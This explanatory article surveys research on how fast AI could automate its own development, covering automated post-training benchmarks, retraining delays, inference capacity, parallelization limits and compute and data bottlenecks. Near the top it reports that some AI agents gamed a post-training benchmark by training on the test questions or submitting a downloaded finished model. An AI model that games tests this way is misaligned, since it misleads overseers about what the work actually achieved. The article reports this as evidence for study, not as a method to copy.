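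In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach another model to program. It started training on about 200,000 examples, lost nearly six hours to an attempt that was too slow to finish, and cut the data to 20,000. The model's score went from zero to 29%, and a final attempt raised it to 37%. The whole run took a little over nine hours and cost less than five dollars in Claude fees, plus chip rental.

Agents also beat the developers' own versions on some narrow targets. One trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent only had to do well on that one test, while Google was building a general assistant. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Any company that runs a fast loop with automatic scoring would face the same problem, because its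 agents could raise the score without improving the model.

Scores have risen quickly since March. *TrainExplorer*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, reports a score of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also built their own harness, which first searches a library of more than 300 papers for training methods that might suit the task. It then changes one part of the procedure at a time, so that the agent can tell which change helped. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0% with this harness and 31.7% with an ordinary one. That 7.3-point gain is larger than the 4.3-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the same comparison.

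But people designed that harness, and a new harness doesn't always help. In the March tests by Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's harness and an open-source one, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's harness but only 7.7% in the open-source one.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the weights instead. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, they used post-training to make a model better at post-training. They built 281 practice tasks from published research, recorded more advanced models working on them, and kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and the model it trained had improved. They fine-tuned a medium-sized open model on those sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, about level with GLM-5.2, a model more than 20 times its size.

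This is close to the loop that the argument for a short window depends on, but Gao and colleagues say they haven't closed it. Their model learned from the work of other AI systems and practised on models smaller than itself. They did not use it to train its own successor. Their results also show that such a loop could get stuck where successes are rare. On hard maths tasks, the recorded agents hardly ever improved anything, so almost no recordings passed the filter and the model had little to learn from. The model still scored zero on competition maths in a shorter version of the benchmark.

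All these experiments used models thousands of times cheaper to train than the leading ones. They show that, at this scale, AI can carry out a round of post-training in less than half a day. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading model can keep improving itself this way for 10 or 20 rounds.

### How much retraining would slow an explosion

If these quicker improvements aren't enough, the company has to go back to training new models. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson gets two quite different answers for how much difference that would make.

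He first estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Now suppose that each turn of the loop has two steps, in which AI first finds better software and then trains a new model with it. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company has to halve the time each step takes. Halving the research step takes the same five doublings. Halving the training step takes a sixth, which doesn't make the model smarter but lets the company train an equally capable one with half the computation, and so in about half the time.

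Needing six doublings instead of five to double the pace of progress is a delay of only about 20%. The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number needed to two. Chan and colleagues' parameters lie in between, at about 2.6 doublings. Adding one for retraining would lengthen their time to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

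Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which starts when a company has just trained an AI that can do all AI research. That training run took 100 days, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. Progress is slow at first because the new training is small compared with the original 100 days. After 60 days, the AI has had the equivalent of only 60% more training. Later, better algorithms make each day of training much more effective, and progress speeds up sharply.

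In the version without retraining, the AI benefits from every improvement at once. Forethought's note says that this suits changes such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper inference, and perhaps fine-tuning. The table shows how long the explosion takes to complete in each version:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Starting doubling time, with research labour held fixed | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
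|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | not calculated |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

"Complete" here means the moment when AI capability in the model goes to infinity, which can't literally happen. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the columns, but they don't measure how long people would have to act. Even in the slowest case, progress starts at ten times today's pace, and the point of no return could come long before the 27 months end.

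Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take about three months when it starts, unless more efficient inference and post-training bring large gains by themselves. He didn't model that exception.

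The gap between a 20% delay and a threefold one comes from different assumptions about what happens before full automation. The calculation with five and six doublings assumes that AI takes over research gradually. The company shortens its training runs as progress speeds up, so they are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, runs still take 100 days when progress reaches that pace. That would make sense if full automation came suddenly, before the company had any reason to shorten them.

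Sudden automation would give outsiders the least notice, but slow training runs would then limit the company's progress for a while, leaving more time to respond. Gradual automation would produce earlier signs of acceleration, but training runs would slow progress less at the end.

The note is rough, as Davidson says. He gives two figures for how much further training the AI has had by day 200, 13-fold in a table and 100-fold in the text. More importantly, both versions of the spreadsheet assume the same returns to research. The version without retraining is realistic only if better harnesses, cheaper inference and post-training can keep producing gains as large as those from new base models, and existing estimates of the returns provide little evidence on whether they can.

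In the spreadsheet with retraining, the company can also keep training the same AI. Some new ideas, such as a different network design, may require training a new AI from scratch, which would probably make the delay longer.

### Why the time for each round matters

The feedback equation treats AI progress as smooth, as if every small improvement immediately helped produce the next. But a company has to finish an improvement before it can use it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps, each of which increases AI capability and takes one generation time.

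If every step takes the same amount of time, only finitely many can finish before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity by then, however much each step adds. It could do so only if the steps kept getting shorter.

The steps also have to get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first step takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into six months. If instead the second step takes half of three months, the third takes a third of three months, the fourth a quarter, and so on, about 30 steps fit into the first year and more than 1,600 into the first two years, but infinitely many never fit into a finite time.

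Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the durations of all the steps add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Adding the same small amount at each step is therefore sufficient if the steps shorten fast enough, but even huge gains can't make up for steps that don't.

Doubling time, which is how long software takes to become twice as good, can fall even if generation time stays the same. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months. The first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second is four times as good as the first, and the third is 16 times as good as the second. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks. After nine months, the software is 128 times as good as at the start.

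So progress could be very fast even if infinite growth is impossible, as Ord himself says. Long training runs might make the change harder to handle in one way. The same total progress would arrive in a few big jumps, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones replaced them.

Some kinds of improvement take much longer than others. Developing a new generation of the machines that print computer chips can take decades, and developing a better way of training base models can take months. An AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds. If an AI could keep improving indefinitely by rewriting its harness, training runs would hardly matter.

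Ord thinks the fastest loops would probably run out of improvements soon, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness may make some progress, but the model inside stays the same. A better notebook and better tools can't help a model recognise a good idea if it lacks the judgement.

Several teams are testing loops of this kind. Gao and colleagues describe Self-Harness, in which an agent looks for weaknesses in its harness, proposes changes and checks that they don't break anything. They also describe Hyperagents, in which the agent can edit the part of the program that does the editing. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported on an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrote its own harness over 80 rounds and raised its score on a test of real programming problems from 20% to 50%,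 with no change to the model. But 80 rounds on one kind of task can't show whether the score would have levelled off at 55% or kept rising, and many of the changes, such as better tools for editing files, are ones a developer can make only once.

If the quick improvements run out, generation times might get longer during an explosion. Forethought expects a company in a hurry to start with the improvements that take effect soonest, particularly post-training, and to move on to slower ones as the quick ones run out. The first few weeks could then be the fastest, so projecting their pace forward would underestimate how long the explosion would last.

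Ord expects generation time to fall to some minimum. Progress would accelerate while generation time was falling, continue at a high but steady rate once it reached the minimum, and slow down as AI approached its limits. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for base models and reinforcement learning. These figures would be more useful than benchmark scores for telling which stage a company was in.

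### Can AI shorten the training runs?

A company could also avoid the wait by making training itself much faster, and AI already helps with this. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, who built it, reported that it sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, or about one day in a three-month run. The saving is small because the calculation is only one part of training. If a part takes up a twentieth of the run, even making it instantaneous would shorten the run by no more than a twentieth.

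Anthropic's gains look much larger. The company asks its Claude models to speed up the code that trains a small language model, and the speedup they achieve has risen from about threefold to about 52-fold. With a 52-fold speedup, a three-month training run would take less than two days.

But there is little reason to expect a similar speedup in a real run. The code in Anthropic's exercise leaves plenty of room for improvement, whereas engineers at the leading companies have spent years tuning the code for their largest models. Meta reported that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, its chips did useful calculations at about 40% of their theoretical maximum speed. Perfect code could have made that run at most about two and a half times as fast, unless it also reduced the number or precision of the calculations. The exercise is evidence that AI is getting good at this kind of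 engineering, but it is weaker evidence that training runs are about to become short.

Bigger savings have to come from algorithms that need less computation. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If a company used all of that gain to save time, it could cut a three-month run to one week in about 17 months at today's pace, or in less than two months at ten times the pace. But the model at the end would be no more capable than the one at the start. Companies normally use better algorithms to train smarter models instead.

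There is also a limit to how much a company can shorten a training run. Training adjusts the weights many thousands of times in sequence, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before, so a company can't speed up a run indefinitely by spreading it over more chips. Forethought assumes in its note that this isn't a problem, but warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if it is. Only the leading companies know how close they are to that limit. Chan and colleagues, who found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would hold back progress, want governments to consider making companies report how close they are.

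## How many AI researchers could existing chips run?

The chips that take months to train a leading model can run a very large number of copies of it afterwards. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about three times as much calculation in training as when the finished model is running, because training also requires calculating how to adjust the model's weights.

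Suppose a company trains a model on 45 trillion tokens in 90 days, or half a trillion a day. The same chips could in principle run the finished model to produce 1.5 trillion tokens a day, about as much text as six million people think in an eight-hour working day. The real number would be several times smaller, because chips spend more time waiting for data when they generate text than when they train.

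Many copies of an AI model can share the same chips. A group of chips holds one set of weights and uses it to generate the next token for many separate tasks at once.

### The estimate of 20 million

Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that one researcher's day of work would take. They say that OpenAI alone can generate around 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. For the researcher's day, they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives

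10^13 tokens per day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

or 20 million. They allow for a researcher-day taking ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so their range runs from two million to 200 million.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first was based on the company's computing capacity for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on the roughly four billion messages ChatGPT sent each day. Assuming each message took 4,000 tokens and other companies' software added a quarter as much again, the total was 20 trillion. Epoch settled on an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

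It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch's post contains three possible conversions:

| What a worker's day is measured by | Tokens per worker-day | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| The speed at which people think in words | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that METR has timed people on | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The amount of calculation in a human brain | none | about 100,000 |

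Epoch combined the first two rows into an estimate of seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Even the low end is about 40 times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch puts at roughly 10,000 people.

These figures measure the amount of work done, and the number of copies running at once could be much smaller. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which equals the output of eight or nine researchers by Chan and colleagues' measure. At that rate, about 2.3 million copies would produce OpenAI's ten trillion tokens a day. A company in a hurry would prefer fewer, faster copies, because when each step depends on the one before, one researcher working nine times as fast can finish much sooner than nine researchers at normal speed.

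### Would expert-level AI cost more to run?

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, but the first system to reach a new level is often more expensive than its predecessors. For example, GPT-6 Astra's price per token is about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Suppose the first expert-level system costs 100 times as much to run as Chan and colleagues assume. The workforce would then be 200,000 instead of 20 million, but it would reach 20 million in less than two years if costs kept falling 13-fold a year. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce would grow somewhat more slowly, because part of the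 past fall in costs came from better hardware.

The figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day is also questionable. Models used that many tokens on RE-Bench, but they may need more to do the work as well as an expert. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of a million output tokens per attempt in its tests on unsolved maths problems, which is equivalent to only two researcher-days. More recent tests have had far larger token budgets.

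*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the best public figures on what hard research costs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 of the most interesting problems still open in August 2026. Five AI models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, and its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384.

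Most of the successful attempts cost around $15 an hour, so eight hours of Astra's work cost about $120. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the 500,000 tokens in Chan and colleagues' researcher-day cost $5, so Astra's day is 24 times as expensive. If prices fairly reflect the chip time used, OpenAI's capacity would support about 800,000 such researchers instead of 20 million.

This correction is rough and might be too large. The Erdős costs include the text Astra read as well as what it wrote, and part of the money went to translating proofs into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may also have done more in eight hours than a mathematician would. On the other hand, these costs cover only the successful attempts. Across all attempts, Adamczewski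 and Bloom spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

The failures matter more than the costs. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems and solved none of those 56. A company with millions of copies could make millions of attempts, but most would be wasted if the model lacks an idea that the proof needs. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those solutions may have needed a better model, far more computation, or both.

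### How many chips would a company spare?

The estimate of 20 million assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to automated research, so ChatGPT would have to shut down. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models in 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. If OpenAI kept most of its customers and gave a tenth of its inference compute to automated research, the central estimate would drop to two million researchers. At Astra's costs on the Erdős problems, it would drop to about 80,000.

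That is still eight times the combined staff of the leading companies. Capacity is probably higher now, since the token figures are a year old and OpenAI's spending on computing power more than doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. So even after all three corrections, existing chips could run a very large research workforce, although "millions" may be too high for the first expert-level systems.

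Chan and colleagues' conversion from tokens to researchers only makes sense for AI that can do a researcher's whole job, which today's agents can't. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its main internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens a second without a break, they would produce 130 billion tokens a day, equal to the work of 260,000 researchers under this conversion. Real agents write less because they spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish. But even a tenth as many tokens would convert to 26,000 researchers, several times the number of people at the company, and METR's central estimate is that the pace of Anthropic's progress has less than doubled.

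### Why more researchers don't mean proportionally faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and one of those months goes on things that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for a training run to finish. AI researchers can shorten only the other nine months:

| Speed-up of the other nine months | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.9 months | 5.3-fold |
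| 100-fold | 1.09 months | 9.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1.009 months | 9.9-fold |
| Unlimited | 1 month | 10-fold |

If a tenth of research time can't be shortened, adding AI copies can't make research more than ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In general, if a share s of the time is fixed and the rest becomes n times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n), which can't exceed 1/s.

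Beyond a certain point, then, it hardly matters whether a company has two million AI researchers or 200 million. The fixed share matters much more. If it were 1%, research could become up to 100 times as fast, and if it were 30%, only about three times. The share could also shrink during an explosion, because once everything else is nearly instant, the researchers would have a strong reason to shorten the wait. They could run smaller experiments, for instance, or stop unpromising ones early. Cutting the wait in the example from a month to two weeks would double the maximum speed-up to about 20-fold.

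Even the work that can go faster is hard to divide among millions of researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that a company could make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers, as the feedback equation implies. In his example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. Unlike a second factory, which doubles the output of robots, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing.

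Trammell sees two main obstacles in AI research. Experiments, like training runs, contain steps that must happen in sequence, and the researchers need to coordinate. A million researchers are useful only if they have different plans, learn from each other's results and can combine their discoveries.

Copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers have advantages over people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, can read the complete record of their experiments, and won't leave to found a rival company. Developers might also be able to train copies to think differently from each other. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work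 together productively.

After that jump, progress would depend on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents, are an early example. If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, another 20 million make no difference until the coordination improves. Trammell describes three possibilities:

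- Coordination improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, and the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold.
- It improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, and an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

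Nobody knows which of these is right, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, to find out at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The expense would be small next to the harm that could come from misjudging how long the window is.

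### Tasks that AI can't do

More AI researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that still need people. More efficient software supplies more AI labour, but only for the tasks AI can already do, so the remaining tasks increasingly hold up research. More capable software lets AI take on new tasks, but if it isn't also more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. In his model, an explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress.

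The bottleneck is less strict than in the ten-month project. People can move to the tasks that AI can't do, and extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can raise total research effort by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With his value of 0.61 for σ, the maximum is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, about 370-fold at 90%, and over 130,000-fold at 99%. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, the maximum at 90% would be only tenfold. Progress would also speed up by less than research effort does, because of duplicated work.

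So progress can still be very fast while humans have to do a few tasks, as long as AI keeps learning to do more of them. To estimate how quickly AI learns these tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of frontier models has doubled every four to seven months. His central estimates are 3.45 for the returns to capability and 1.07 for the returns to efficiency, both above the threshold of 1. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations, and an explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations.

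On these figures, the number of AI researchers each chip can run is more likely to hold back an explosion than the tasks AI can't do. But both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the one for capability also starts below 1. METR's tasks may also be poor evidence about the hardest parts of research, such as deciding which problem to work on. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate. Tadepalli's 49% also doesn't account for the possibility that AI researchers run out of chips for their experiments.

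### Do the researchers need more chips for experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the price of computing power and how much computing power went into research.

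From these they calculated the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can substitute for computing power, and a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing without more chips.

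When Whitfill and Wu count computing power itself, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute for it. When they count experiments instead, and assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the company's largest training runs, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

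An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of computing power halves, and a company triples its computing power per employee. It then spends 1.5 times as much on computing per employee, so it seems to be replacing people with chips, and the elasticity is about 1.6.

If the company's largest training run has also become ten times as big, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only three tenths as many per employee. It still spends more per employee on experiments than it did before, so it apparently can't do without them, and the elasticity is about 0.75.

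Whitfill and Wu consider it unclear which version is right, and the data are too weak to decide. They had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The headcounts also include people who don't do research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

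If the second version is right, a software-driven explosion is very unlikely. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion, so the company can still run only the same number of frontier-sized experiments. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could reliably predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one takes now. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but small experiments may reveal little about which ideas will work in much larger models.

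A few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Tom Davidson had replied to a similar objection from Epoch AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Epoch had pointed out that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. In Davidson's formula, the limit of about 30-fold on the speed-up from unlimited AI labour assumes an elasticity of 0.83. Other values give very different limits:

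| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Davidson thinks a maximum below ten is implausible for AI research. Abundant AI labour could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and run them on a smaller scale, and he thinks a washing machine factory has no equivalent to much of this. Economists also usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates cover the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster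 if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one.

He also disputes the idea that experiments must keep pace in size with the largest training runs. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument that such experiments aren't indispensable. It is weaker evidence that algorithms would keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew enormously over the same decade and may have made up for the shortage of frontier-sized experiments.

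Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold, so it would limit the late stages of an explosion more than the early ones. After allowing for the shortage, he very tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Even with the manufacturing figure, which he considers too pessimistic, a year's worth of today's software progress could at first take as little as two months.

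## Can AI research advance without data from the outside world?

Scientists in most fields have to wait for data from the outside world. A drug against ageing may take decades to test, but a researcher trying a new way to train language models gets a score as soon as the run ends. The experiment and the scoring both happen on the company's own computers, and an AI agent can change the code and try again immediately. The case for a short window assumes that AI can learn everything it needs from such experiments.

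A small-scale example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, AI agents had contributed four of the recent improvements, according to METR (2026). In *Expenditure Horizon*, published that July, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It also estimated that people became better value than AI agents once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,000. This preliminary result suggests that the agents got stuck early, even though they could score every attempt.

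### Replacing human examples

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths and programming problems, reduces the need for human-written data because nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Some researchers also let the model write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets itself problems chosen so that it learns as much as possible, then solves them. It did better overall at programming and maths than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had picked. The paper's term "zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the underlying model had already learned from a great deal of human text.

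The approach also works fairly well on longer tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), an agent practised on AI-generated tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It completed about 60% of the test tasks, compared with 63% for an agent that practised on human-made tasks. But *CPMobius* (2026) warns that models trained without human data can collapse or become repetitive.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the model already getting some tasks right. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that companies therefore need huge numbers of demonstrations from human experts in every field. For example, recruiters advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

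AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts is slowing the work. To build exercises in resisting malicious instructions, for example, he needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. AI research therefore still relies on outside data and human experts, and the argument for a short window depends on AI taking over this work too.

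Some AI research is also expensive to test. Engineers can test a faster way of running a model almost at once, but a new network design may show its benefit only in a large training run. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check. This could cause "growth spurts" that soon end, once the parts of training that AI can't improve slow the rest. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction in the self-improvement loop will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

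### Would a shortage of data stop an explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published in September, divides AI progress into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software-driven intelligence explosion, and in the third, AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Companies could run short of three kinds of data:

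| What is missing | Example | Effect during the explosion, according to Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more of the same | More programming exercises of the same difficulty | Not significant |
| Quality: better examples of skills the data already cover | Harder exercises, or expert solutions to them | Slows progress once AI needs better examples than people can provide |
| Coverage: skills or knowledge the data don't contain | How to operate machines in a factory | Slows progress when AI invents methods that nobody has written about |

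Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. Companies have plenty of code to train on but much less material that shows how good researchers choose their projects. They might have to record researchers' screens or build exercises for most parts of the job. This would postpone the explosion but not slow it once it started.

During the explosion, the AI would work in the company's own research department. If it is bad at some part of the work, the company can watch it fail, write better tests and build exercises to fix the problem. Human experts can help until fairly late. The amount of data matters little because better software, by definition, gets the same abilities from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

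Data quality is more of a problem. Until now, companies have mostly improved their data by filtering out bad text and collecting more of what skilled people know. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best people, it can no longer get better data from them. It then has to think for a long time to produce better examples than any it has seen, or set problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects both methods to work, but at a higher cost.

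Much of what researchers call software progress may be better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggested in February 2026. An experiment in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models on different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs 3.7 times. Most of the collections were selected from the same crawl of the web, and selection can't keep improving a fixed stock of text forever. If past gains came largely from selecting better text, estimates based on them may overstate the returns to research effort during an intelligence explosion.

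The models in the experiment were tiny, however, and larger ones may benefit less from careful filtering. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also pointed out that automated researchers could make many of the same improvements by trying different data and measuring the results. So even if past progress depended on data, future progress could still speed up once AI did this work.

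Training data will be scarce for methods that AI itself invents. Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, nothing comparable will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough for a model that needs many examples. AI might therefore fall behind human researchers on the methods it invented, even if it matches them on older ones. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". The company can address it by having AI write a large and varied body of material about the new method, which takes time and computing power.

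Forethought mainly argues that these problems slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. Suppose it would take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and another month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, Forethought calculates, the first would last six months and the second six weeks, so the second would still be much shorter.

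But the slowdown might grow from one step to the next, perhaps because exercises become harder to check as they get more difficult. At the median values in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each software doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so a slowdown that grew by just over 3% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. With Chan and colleagues' figure of 76%, the slowdown would have to grow by more than 30% per doubling.

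Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a model result. Doubling the length would extend Chan and colleagues' 17 months to 34, but their calculation with a two-week first doubling would rise only from about eight weeks to 15.

### Does AI first have to learn from fewer examples?

People learn from far less data than AI does. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but Waymo and Tesla needed at least thousands of times as much data, even counting the teenager's whole childhood as training.

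Bigger models need fewer examples, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. His argument uses a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

prediction error = minimum error + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and a and b are constants. When a developer divides computing power between N and D in the best way, the N term is about 0.82 times the size of the D term. An infinitely large model would remove the N term. The D term could then become 1.82 times as large without increasing the total error, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. That is much smaller than the data gap between people and AI, which is at least a factor of thousands.

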